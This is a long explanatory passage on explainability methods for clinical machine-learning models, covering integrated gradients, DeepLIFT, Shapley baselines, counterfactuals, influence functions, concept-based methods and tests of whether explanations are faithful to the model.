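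f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

Gradient-based scores can miss an important input where the model's output has stopped changing. For example, suppose a model's only input is x, and its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a saliency map and gradient times input both give x a score of 0, even though x raised the output from 0 to 1. A mortality model could behave like this if its predicted risk stopped rising above some level of lactate. Lactate would then get a score of 0 for the patients with the highest levels.

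Integrated gradients avoids the problem by adding up gradients along the whole route from the baseline to the input. For input x and baseline x′, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score of feature i as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the network's output, and α moves from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the route and 0 along the second half. The average gradient is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

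In practice, the computer adds up the gradients at 20 to 300 points along the route from the baseline to the input. Developers can easily check the result using completeness. If the scores don't roughly sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and the baseline, they need more points. This check tests only the arithmetic, so it would not detect a badly chosen baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The scores clustered on a few spots that looked like lesions, and were positive around the spots' edges and negative inside. This suggests that the network relied on the lesions' boundaries.

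DeepLIFT compares the network's responses to two inputs instead of adding up many gradients. One is the actual input, and the other is a reference input, or baseline, that the user supplies. The method records how much each neuron's value differs between the two, then passes the difference in the output back layer by layer. Each step has a multiplier, equal to the change in that step's output divided by the change in its input.

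The saturating function shows how DeepLIFT works. A network could compute it as u = 1 − x, then h = max(0, u), then f = 1 − h. When x goes from 0 to 2, u falls by 2, h falls by 1 and f rises by 1. Dividing each change by the one before it gives multipliers of −1, 1/2 and −1, whose product is 1/2. Multiplying that by the change of 2 in x gives a score of 1, the same as integrated gradients. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, and McDermid and colleagues chose it for their ventilator networks.

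DeepLIFT's weakness is that its scores depend on how the network is built as well as on what it predicts. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that give identical outputs for every input and showed that DeepLIFT assigns different input scores in each. An engineer could therefore rewrite a model without changing its predictions and still get different explanations. Integrated gradients and SHAP do not have this problem, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023).

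Well-founded methods can also disagree. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline is 0 for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, because it remains the smaller one as both inputs increase proportionally from the baseline. The Shapley value gives each input half the credit, because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. Both sets of scores sum to the output of 1, and both methods satisfy reasonable axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

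### The choice of baseline

We could keep the same patient with abnormal lactate and blood pressure and change only the reference population, for example to intensive care patients, who often have high lactate.

| | Original population | New population |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with neither known | 10% | 30% |
| Risk with lactate alone | 25% | 35% |
| Risk with blood pressure alone | 20% | 50% |
| Risk with both | 60% | 60% |
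| Lactate's score | 27.5 points | 7.5 points |
| Blood pressure's score | 22.5 points | 22.5 points |

Lactate has gone from the more important feature to a minor one, although the patient, the model and the prediction are the same. Both sets of scores are valid, but one explains why this patient's risk is higher than that of the original population, and the other explains why it is higher than that of patients in intensive care. A clinician who sees only a bar chart with lactate at the top cannot tell which group the patient is being compared with.

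Using a single input as the baseline can also cause problems. Chen and colleagues give an example with a linear model that uses height, weight and sex. If the data code men as 0 and women as 1, a baseline of all zeros gives a man's sex a score of 0. If the codes are reversed, his sex gets a score of −10 in an equivalent model. Using the average patient as the baseline removes this discrepancy, but that patient is partly male and partly female, unlike anyone in the training data.

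For images, developers often use a black picture as the baseline. Integrated gradients then always gives black pixels a score of 0, because they match the baseline. This is a problem for chest X-rays, where air looks dark and a collapsed lung can show up as a dark region.

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users ask themselves "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits they used a black background as the reference, and for DNA they averaged the scores over several shuffled copies of the sequence. *ISeeU* (2019), which applied DeepLIFT to a network predicting deaths in intensive care, notes that the reference can come from medical knowledge or from the average of each input. Healthy values and average values could give quite different explanations, since the average intensive care patient is already very ill. Both are reasonable references, so the developer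 needs to state which one the scores use.

### Correlated features

Removing a feature means replacing its value, commonly in one of two ways. Marginal Shapley values use replacements drawn from the reference population without regard to the features already known. Conditional Shapley values use replacements drawn only from people who resemble the patient on those known features.

Suppose a model uses arm circumference and ignores body mass index (BMI), but the two always rise and fall together. The average predicted risk is 10%, and this patient's arm circumference raises it to 30%. Under the marginal approach, knowing only the BMI leaves the prediction at 10%, so arm circumference gets all 20 percentage points of the increase and BMI gets none. Under the conditional approach, BMI reveals arm circumference, so knowing either one takes the prediction to 30%. Each gets 10 points, even though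 the model never uses BMI.

On real data, conditional Shapley values can assign importance to features the model does not use. Chen and colleagues cite a mortality model that did not use BMI, yet conditional Shapley values gave BMI high importance. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional method gave non-zero scores to the other seven.

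The marginal approach can instead create combinations of values that no real patient could have, as can the shuffling in permutation importance. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) warns that such unrealistic inputs can make the scores misleading.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. An engineer looking for a bug can use marginal values to find which inputs the model actually uses. Someone checking for discrimination may prefer conditional values, which can reveal whether a model that isn't given ethnicity has in effect reconstructed it from postcode and income.

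But conditional values are much harder to estimate. Few patients share an exact height, let alone an exact height, weight and blood pressure. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if each of a patient's values is unique in the data, a direct calculation gives every feature the same score. Analysts can instead group similar patients together, but the scores then depend on how similar patients must be to share a group.

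Some researchers would fill in missing values using a diagram of which features cause which. This is more principled, but no such diagram exists for most medical datasets. The term "interventional" can also confuse readers, because many papers use it for the marginal approach, while *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses it for the approach that needs the causal diagram.

This limits what the axioms can prove. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the Shapley value is unique only once someone has chosen v, which includes choosing the baseline and how to handle correlations. The axioms hold for v but may fail for the model. In the BMI example, BMI changes v under the conditional approach, so giving it 10 points is consistent with the dummy axiom, even though the model doesn't use it.

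### Output scale, sampling and image patches

A model's output can be a probability, log-odds or a yes-or-no decision. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that switching between them can change the signs of the scores and which feature ranks first. In the lactate example, suppose the baseline is one typical patient and the screen shows only an alarm when the risk exceeds 50%. The alarm goes off only when both abnormal values are present, so each feature gets half the credit and lactate no longer scores higher.

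LIME and KernelSHAP use random sampling, so they can give different scores for the same patient when run twice. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook this uncertainty in LIME. Taking more samples reduces the variation but takes longer. Fixing the random numbers makes the result repeatable but no more accurate, so a developer should repeat the calculation with different random numbers and report how much the scores vary.

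For images, LIME scores patches instead of pixels. A separate program first divides the picture into regions of similar pixels, and LIME then greys out some of them. All the pixels in a patch share one score. If a patch contains both the edge of a tumour and some healthy tissue, the explanation can't show which of them mattered, though a different division of the same scan might separate them. Patch scores also can't represent some patterns. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, which depends on the colour of the whole picture rather than any single patch. A scanner that gives all its images a slight tint could mislead a medical model in the same way, and patch scores would be poorly suited to detecting the problem.

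### What a score does not mean

The Shapley value averages an input's effect over different orders of adding the inputs, so it need not match the effect of any particular change. In the example, lactate's score is 27.5 points, but making lactate unknown while leaving blood pressure unchanged lowers the prediction by 40 points, to 20%. Similarly, the prediction would not necessarily fall by 27.5 points if lactate were normal.

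The score also doesn't measure a causal effect in the patient. Chen and colleagues explain that marginal Shapley values describe interventions on the model's inputs, not on the things those inputs represent. Entering a lower lactate value changes the prediction, but treating a patient to lower their lactate may not improve their chances of survival. Similarly, an accurate attribution for the pneumonia model would show that asthma lowers the predicted risk, even though asthma doesn't make pneumonia less dangerous.

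A score also doesn't indicate whether the prediction is right. Efficiency and completeness guarantee that the scores add up to whatever the model predicted, even if the prediction is badly wrong.

Treating scores as hints and testing them another way is safer. Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, using Scottish records of 245,614 people over 50 to predict falls and related injuries. They trained an opaque forest of decision trees, computed SHAP scores, and used patterns in the scores to redesign a conventional statistical model. The scores suggested dropping 22 of its 58 features, adding curved terms for age and alcohol, and adding 221 interactions between pairs of features.

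On patients held out from training, the conventional model's C-index (a version of the AUC for the time until an event) rose from 0.805 to 0.815. The forest reached 0.820. The gain is real but small, and it shows that the suggestions helped prediction, not that any of the 221 interactions causes falls.

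## How do counterfactuals, training cases and concepts explain a prediction?

A counterfactual explanation describes how much the inputs would have to change for the model to predict something else. A feature attribution doesn't show this, only which inputs mattered. Other methods explain a prediction by pointing to patients in the training data, or by translating a network's internal numbers into terms clinicians use, such as "fluid around the lung".

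### The smallest change that alters a prediction

Suppose a hospital alarm sounds when

2 × lactate + 0.1 × heart rate > 17

A patient with a lactate of 4 and a heart rate of 110 scores 8 + 11 = 19, so the alarm sounds. If the lactate had been 3, or the heart rate 90, the score would have been 17 and the alarm would not have sounded. Each of these two conditions gives a counterfactual explanation, which a nurse can understand without knowing the formula.

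Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, treat the search for a counterfactual as an optimisation problem. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights, whereas this search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input. For an original input x, a changed input x′ and a target prediction y′, it solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

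The squared term penalises missing the target, and d penalises moving away from the original patient. The computer finds the best x′ for one value of λ, raises λ, and repeats until the prediction is close enough to the target. The search can get stuck on a poor answer, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points.

The answer depends heavily on how d measures distance. In raw units, lowering lactate by 1 looks like a much smaller change than lowering heart rate by 20. But if the hospital recorded heart rate in beats per second, the same change would be only 0.33, and heart rate would look like the easier one to move. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest dividing each change by how much that feature usually varies:

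d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance between people's values and the median value. If it is 1 for lactate and 15 for heart rate, the lactate change has a length of 1 and the heart-rate change has a length of 1.33, so changing lactate gives the closest counterfactual. In a population whose lactate varies half as much, the lactate change has a length of 2, so changing heart rate gives the closest counterfactual instead. A counterfactual can therefore depend on a reference population, as a Shapley value does.

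Summing absolute changes also tends to leave most features unchanged. If d summed the squares of the scaled changes instead, the best answer in the first population would be a lactate of 3.36 and a heart rate of 102.8, which is harder to understand than "lactate 3".

Wachter and colleagues show that a poorly chosen distance can produce unrealistic counterfactuals, using a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. With an unscaled squared distance, the search gave students fractional and negative values for race. When the researchers allowed only the two real codes for race, one counterfactual raised a student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4. With the scaled absolute distance and the same restriction, the counterfactuals changed the exam score but not the earlier grades. For the two black students, they also changed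 race to white, which showed that the model's predictions for them depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove that the prediction is independent of race, because it describes only one of the many ways to change the prediction.

### Sparsity, proximity, plausibility and diversity

Researchers usually want counterfactuals to have four properties. Proximity means that the changed input stays close to the original, and sparsity means that few features change. Plausibility means that the changed input could describe a real person. Diversity means that a set of counterfactuals offers different ways to get the other prediction, which helps when the closest one requires changing something nobody can change, such as age.

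DiCE (diverse counterfactual explanations) is a widely known method that addresses all four, though not in the same way. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, search for k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ at once by minimising

(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The yloss part penalises counterfactuals that do not reach the desired prediction y. It drops to zero once a counterfactual is safely past the threshold, so more extreme changes do not reduce it further. The dist part favours counterfactuals close to the original input.

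The determinant det(K) is larger when the counterfactuals are more diverse. Each entry of the table K is 1/(1 + the distance between two counterfactuals). For two identical counterfactuals, every entry is 1 and the determinant is 0. If two counterfactuals are a distance of 1 apart, the off-diagonal entries fall to 0.5 and the determinant rises to 1 − 0.5² = 0.75.

DiCE handles sparsity and plausibility outside the formula. For sparsity, it generates the counterfactuals first, then resets continuous features that changed only slightly to their original values, as long as the prediction stays changed. For plausibility, it relies on users to set allowed ranges, name the features that may change, and supply causal rules for filtering the results.

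Those rules matter because, on an income dataset, more than a third of the counterfactuals that changed a person's education were infeasible. Most of the infeasible ones included a higher degree but no increase in age.

On four datasets about income, loans, credit and bail, nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals changed the prediction. Mothilal and colleagues also tested whether a handful of them conveys how the model behaves near the original case. In place of a person, they used a simple program that gives each new case the label of the nearest example it has seen. With four counterfactuals on the income data, the program scored 0.44 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, against 0.19 for LIME's linear model. It usually beat LIME elsewhere too, but its scores probably overstate what a person would learn from the same examples, and the researchers left tests with people for later.

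More recent methods try to build plausibility into the search. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) describes methods that keep counterfactuals in regions where real data are dense. This should rule out implausible cases such as a ten-year-old with a doctorate, but a counterfactual that fits the data may still make no medical sense. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025), which generates altered heart traces, notes that a trace can change the prediction and still show a waveform no clinician could interpret. The paper reports interviews with three practitioners about this, which are enough to guide a design but too few to validate it.

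Counterfactuals can also be unstable. In the alarm example, a lactate of 3 would put the patient exactly on the threshold, and a reading of 3.1 would set off the alarm again. *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* (2025) tested several leading methods for data recorded over time and found their counterfactuals highly sensitive to small random noise, which bedside measurements always contain.

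### Why a counterfactual is not treatment advice

A doctor could silence the alarm by giving the patient a drug that slows the heart to 90 beats a minute. That would change the prediction but not whatever had raised the lactate. The counterfactual correctly describes how the model behaves at that heart rate, but it is useless as a guide to treatment.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, give a similar example. A hospital uses a model based partly on symptoms to turn away visitors who probably have Covid. A counterfactual might suggest that a visitor suppress a cough with cough drops. The visitor would then be admitted while still infected. The model learned from people who hadn't altered their symptoms to get in, so it may be wrong about people who have.

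A second causal problem is that inputs affect one another. The heart drug might also reduce blood flow and raise lactate to 4.5. The score would then be 9 + 9 = 18, and the alarm would keep sounding. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) shows that, for this reason, actions based on the nearest counterfactual can take more effort than necessary or be impossible. It proposes searching over actions and their knock-on effects instead. That method would correctly predict the drug's effect on the alarm, but could still recommend the drug if it silenced the alarm.

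König and colleagues look for the least demanding action that is likely enough to improve the person's real condition. This requires knowing what causes what, which is the hard part for most treatments. According to *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), existing methods still typically aim only to change the prediction.

McDermid and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals could indicate what changes in a patient's state or treatment would allow discharge from hospital, but this holds only if the model's inputs also cause recovery. Their other suggestion is safer. Clinicians often have information that the model lacks, such as a biopsy result, and can use a counterfactual to judge whether that information should overturn the prediction.

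Wachter and colleagues also proposed that people use counterfactuals to check their records for errors, a more modest use that needs no causal model. If the bedside monitor reads 90 and the record shows 110, the nurse knows that this mistake set off the alarm.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. McDermid and colleagues mention a stop sign with added noise, which looks unchanged to a person but is no longer recognised by an automated car. The search for an adversarial example can use the same optimisation as the search for a counterfactual. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods of the two kinds are equivalent.

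Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, distinguishes the two in two ways. An adversarial example must be misclassified, while the new prediction in a counterfactual may well be correct. A counterfactual should also be as close as possible to the original, whereas an attacker can accept any change that works. The patient on the heart drug resembles an adversarial example in the first respect, since the patient is still ill and the alarm is wrongly silent.

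Explanations and attacks also have different aims. An explanation should change a few features by amounts that people notice and understand. Attacks on image models usually make tiny changes to many pixels, and *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that the goal is often a change nobody can see. A radiologist can learn nothing from such a change about why the model classified a scan as cancerous.

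An adversarial example tells the developer that the model is fragile. Researchers disagree about the cause. One theory that Freiesleben reviews is that models learn patterns that people don't use, which predict well but fail when the input changes slightly. McDermid and colleagues place adversarial examples in development and approval, where engineers can use them to make the model more robust, and not at the bedside.

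### Tracing a prediction to its training cases

An influential instance is a training case that strongly affected the model or one of its predictions. The direct way to find one is to delete a case, retrain the model and see what changes. Testing every case this way in a dataset of 20,000 patients means training 20,000 more models.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. It estimates how much the model's error on a test patient would change if a training case z had been absent:

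change in loss ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, meaning the error on one case, and n is the number of training cases. The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the error on z changes with each model parameter, and ∇L(z_test) does the same for the test patient. A positive result means that deleting z would make the test prediction worse.

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that measures how sharply the average training error curves as the parameters change. The sharper the curve, the less the parameters shift when a case is deleted. In a model with one parameter, 1,000 training cases and a gradient of 2 for z, deleting z shifts the parameter by about 2/(5 × 1,000) = 0.0004 if H is 5. If H is 0.5, because few other patients constrain that parameter, the shift is ten times as large, so unusual patients can have a lot of influence.

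Koh and Liang demonstrated this by planting a fault in a model's training data. They removed 20 of the 24 children under ten from a dataset of about 20,000 diabetic patients, then trained a logistic regression to predict readmission to hospital. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children in the test data. The cause was hard to find from the model's weights, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one marking a patient as a child. But for a misclassified child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

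Influence scores can also help clean a dataset. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a collection of emails, and found the errors faster by checking the most influential emails first than by checking at random or starting with those the model fitted worst.

### How far to trust influence estimates

The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible error and that the error surface is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point. Logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights meets both assumptions, and its estimates closely match the results of actual retraining. Deep networks usually violate both. Their Hessian may not have an inverse, so researchers add a damping term. It is also far too large to invert directly, so they have to approximate.

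Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual changes for an image network with only 2,616 parameters. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found the estimates fairly accurate for small, shallow networks but often wrong for very deep or wide ones.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) partly defend influence estimates in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* Retraining from scratch can produce a quite different network, whereas the usual estimate starts from the trained network and stays near it. The estimates therefore approximate how the trained network would adjust to losing a case while keeping its other predictions roughly the same, rather than the result of retraining without it. This is good enough for finding mislabelled records, but it doesn't establish that the hospital's model would have predicted correctly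 if a certain patient's record had never been in the data.

Retraining the model without a case may not reliably show that case's influence either. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same case can look critical in one training run and irrelevant in the next, because training involves random choices. Deleting cases one at a time can also miss the effect of a group. If 200 records share the same error, deleting any one of them has almost no effect.

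The most careful recent test of influence methods used language models. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, and kept the test questions that a model got right only when it had seen those sentences. They then measured what share of the ten sentences ranked most influential contained the pattern or fact. The share reached 86% for one grammatical pattern but was at most 35% for facts. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the best influence method scored 30%, while a keyword search scored 100%. Many of the other sentences in the top ten were indirectly relevant.

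None of this evidence comes from medicine, and clinical models are often much smaller. Even so, an investigator who suspects that certain records caused an error should use influence scores to identify records worth checking, then retrain the model several times without the whole suspect group.

### Prototypes

A prototype is a case that represents many others. Developers can get a rough picture of a model's overall behaviour by looking at its predictions for a few prototypes from the training data. To explain a prediction for a single patient, they can show the training case that the model treats as most similar. Jia and colleagues point out that an influential case need not be representative. The four children in the readmission data had enormous influence but resembled hardly anyone else. A typical older patient would make a better prototype, yet deleting that patient would barely affect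 the model because many similar patients would remain.

A training image can strongly influence a prediction even when it doesn't resemble the input. Koh and Liang examined a network that distinguishes dogs from fish and found that some of the training images that most helped it recognise a particular fish were pictures of dogs.

Doctors habitually compare a patient with earlier ones, so prototypes suit them. But prototypes do not explain why two cases match, a limitation they also have in Rudin's bird-recognition network. Prototypes that developers select after training an ordinary network have a further weakness, because the network does not use them to make its prediction.

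### Testing a network for a clinical concept

Concept-based methods ask whether a network uses an idea that clinicians already have. The best known is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018). To test an eye-disease network for the concept "microaneurysm", a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, a developer would:

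1. Collect images that show microaneurysms and a random set of other images.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations, the numbers that one of its layers produces.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction that points towards the microaneurysm images is the concept vector, v.
4. For each image of a given disease grade, calculate whether a small step along v would raise the network's score for that grade.

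The TCAV score is the share of a grade's images for which moving towards a concept would raise the model's score for that grade. A TCAV score of 0.9 for "microaneurysm" means that this happens for 90% of the images, but it doesn't measure how large the increases are. Because almost any set of images produces a vector, the developer repeats the procedure with many random sets and discards concepts whose TCAV scores look no different from chance.

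Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease. For the mildest grade, TCAV gave a high score to a type of bleeding that doctors associate with more serious disease. This was consistent with the network's tendency to rate mild cases as moderate, and it gave specialists a specific association to dispute. TCAV's results depend on the example images used to define each concept. If most of the microaneurysm images came from one camera, the concept vector might partly represent that camera.

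### Building concepts into the model

A concept bottleneck model predicts the concepts first and then computes its final prediction from those alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues built one that grades arthritis from knee X-rays by first estimating features such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint. It was about as accurate as an ordinary network. A doctor who sees that it has missed a bone spur can correct that value and get a new grade. Simulating such corrections with the recorded labels reduced the grading error, but real doctors would sometimes correct the model wrongly.

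These models need concept labels for the training images, and labelling takes experts' time. The concept values can also carry hidden information. A bone-spur score of 0.71 instead of 0.74 might encode something else about the knee that helps the final prediction, so the score no longer measures only bone spurs. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues described this leakage in 2021.

### Finding features without naming them first

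Both of these approaches find only the concepts that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder works the other way round. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations h of the first one as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + ... + aₘdₘ

Each d is a learned direction, b is a constant, and training pushes most of the a values to zero for any one image. Researchers then look at the images that have a high a value for a particular direction and try to name what those images have in common.

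In 2025, Bouzid and colleagues applied this to MAIRA-2, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. They found features that corresponded to catheters, pacemakers, enlarged hearts and fluid around the lungs. *Mammo-SAE* (2025) did the same for a breast-imaging model and found features for masses and suspicious calcium deposits, which often lined up with the regions experts had marked. It also found confounding features.

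If a feature matches an expert's markings, that supports the name a researcher has given it, but the model might, for example, represent fluid around the lungs and hardly use it. A stronger check is to raise or lower the feature artificially and see whether the output changes as expected. When Bouzid and colleagues tried this, the model's reports changed in the intended way only some of the time.

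## How can one tell whether an explanation is true to the model?

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. It is mainly a concern with post-hoc explanations, which are less faithful than those from an interpretable model, as Jia and colleagues note.

### Faithful, plausible and correct

Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility and correctness. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to the person reading it, and a prediction is correct if it matches the patient's actual condition. Suppose a chest X-ray network diagnoses pneumonia from the word "portable" on the image and ignores the lungs, and each diagnosis comes with a heat map of the pixels that supposedly mattered.

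| Patient | Heat map highlights | Network's diagnosis | Property present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | The word "portable" | Pneumonia | Faithfulness only |
| Healthy | A harmless shadow on the lung | Pneumonia | Plausibility only |
| Has pneumonia | An empty corner of the image | Pneumonia | Correctness only |

A radiologist would probably reject the first heat map, although it is the only one that reveals the fault. The second is the most dangerous because it supports a wrong diagnosis with a reason a doctor might accept.

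Many evaluations compare heat maps with regions that experts have marked. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that this confuses plausibility with faithfulness. A method whose heat maps always matched radiologists' markings would get a perfect score, but would be wrong every time about a network that relies on other parts of the image.

### Deleting and inserting features

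The most common test of faithfulness removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the prediction changes. The deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the features by their scores.
2. Replace the top feature with a baseline value and record the new prediction.
3. Do the same with the next feature, and continue until none are left.
4. Plot the predictions and calculate the area under the curve.

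The deletion test replaces features with baseline values, starting with those the explanation ranks as most important, and measures the area under the curve of the model's prediction. If the ranking is good, the prediction falls quickly and the area is small. The insertion test starts with every feature at its baseline and restores them in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area. Evaluators usually compare both results with those from a random order.

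The earlier example of lactate and blood pressure shows how much depends on the baseline. The model predicts a 60% risk of death, and the table shows how that risk falls as the features return to "unknown". The area under the curve is its average height.

| Ranking | Original population | Intensive care population |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 60, 20, 10 (area 27.5) | 60, 50, 30 (area 47.5) |
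| Blood pressure first | 60, 25, 10 (area 30) | 60, 35, 30 (area 40) |

Ranking lactate first is better for the original population, and ranking blood pressure first is better for intensive care patients. These rankings match the Shapley values for each population. So an explanation can fail this test just because the evaluator and the developer chose different baselines, and if they chose the same one, a pass is weaker evidence than it seems.

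Results also vary between studies. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) found that SHAP's order clearly beat a random one in both tests across 30 sales series. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), which replaced deleted features with random numbers, found that SHAP's average insertion score was worse than a random baseline's. The two studies used different models and data, so their results don't contradict each other, but a developer can't assume that a method that passed on one task will pass on another.

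The test's main weakness is that it creates unrealistic inputs. A scan with grey squares over it is unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may drop because of the squares themselves, regardless of what they cover. A method called ROAR (remove and retrain) is meant to separate the two effects by deleting the top-ranked features from the training data as well and training a new model. This takes a lot of computation, and it tests a different model from the one in use. If two features carry the same information and only one is deleted, the new model can use the other.

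*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes another problem, identified in the work that introduced a later method called ROAD. The shape of the deleted area can itself reveal the answer, as a tumour-shaped hole in a scan would. ROAD fills the holes with estimated values and avoids retraining.

Even a realistic replacement wouldn't make these tests conclusive. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that they measure only the output, and a network may reach the same output from the altered image by a different internal route. Developers can also design explanations to score well. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) introduces a method that optimises the insertion and deletion curves directly, on the stated assumption that they measure something desirable. Because the method is optimised for these curves, a good score on them is weak evidence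 of anything else.

### Randomising the model's weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed a simpler check. The evaluator replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, which destroys what it has learned, and runs the explanation method again. If the heat map hardly changes, it can't have depended on what the network learned. In a second version, the evaluator shuffles the labels in the training data, trains a new network on the shuffled data and compares its explanations with the original network's.

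One method that failed was guided backpropagation, a gradient method that drops negative signals as it works back through the network. Its maps can look convincing because they trace the outlines in a picture, but they would look much the same for a network that had not learned to detect pneumonia.

Sarpong and Commey call the check necessary but not sufficient. A perfectly faithful method with all its rankings reversed would still pass, because the rankings would change when the weights did.

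### Repeating the explanation after a small change

A nurse who measures a patient's heart rate twice may get 90 and then 91. If the model's prediction stays the same but the explanation changes completely, the nurse has reason to doubt the explanation. Evaluators test for this by making many small changes to an input and recording the largest change in the explanation's scores.

Gradient methods often do badly. Sarpong and Commey describe studies in which tiny changes to an image barely changed the prediction but substantially altered the heat map. The function from the section on gradients, which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, shows how this can happen. Between x = 0.99 and x = 1.01, the output changes only from 0.99 to 1, but the gradient drops from 1 to 0.

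The weakness of this test is that both gradients are right. The test measures stability, but a faithful explanation has to change where the model's behaviour changes. For example, an explanation that listed "age" first for every patient would be perfectly stable, but it would usually be wrong.

### Planting a shortcut

The tests so far have no known correct answer to compare an explanation against, because nobody knows which features the model used. An evaluator can create one by planting a fault. For a model that reads clinical notes, the evaluator could add a meaningless word to the notes of most patients who died, train the model, and confirm that adding the word to other notes raises the predicted risk of death. A faithful method should then rank that word among the most important features.

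LIME passed an informal test with a planted shortcut in the wolf and husky experiment. Sarpong and Commey recommend planting shortcuts especially for text, where many real shortcuts are also single words or stock phrases.

Passing a planted-fault test shows only that an explanation method can find similar faults. A method that finds a planted word may still miss a tint that a scanner adds to all its images. Evaluators can also plant only the faults they think of.

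No single test is enough, and the tests don't agree well with each other. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that ranked highest on one faithfulness measure often ranked last on another.

### When explanations disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between the methods' rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. A doctor could therefore see a different measurement ranked as most important depending on which method the supplier had installed.

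Explanation methods can rank features differently without any of them being wrong. Saliency maps and Shapley values, for example, measure different things, so there is no reason to expect the same ranking. Sarpong and Commey suggest checking first that both methods explain the same output and the same features, then comparing their baselines and how they remove features, then measuring the sampling error in each. The methods really disagree only if all of these match.

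Another kind of disagreement appears when developers retrain a model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete, where complete means that no two features are tied. If income and debt-to-income ratio carry similar information, two training runs can produce equally good models, one relying more on income and the other more on the ratio. A faithful ranking must then order the two features differently for each model, but a stable ranking must be the same for both, and a complete ranking can't avoid the conflict by tying them.

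A survey of 77 public datasets found unstable rankings in 68% of them. As a remedy, it proposes training at least 25 models, averaging their SHAP scores and reporting ties where the order keeps changing.

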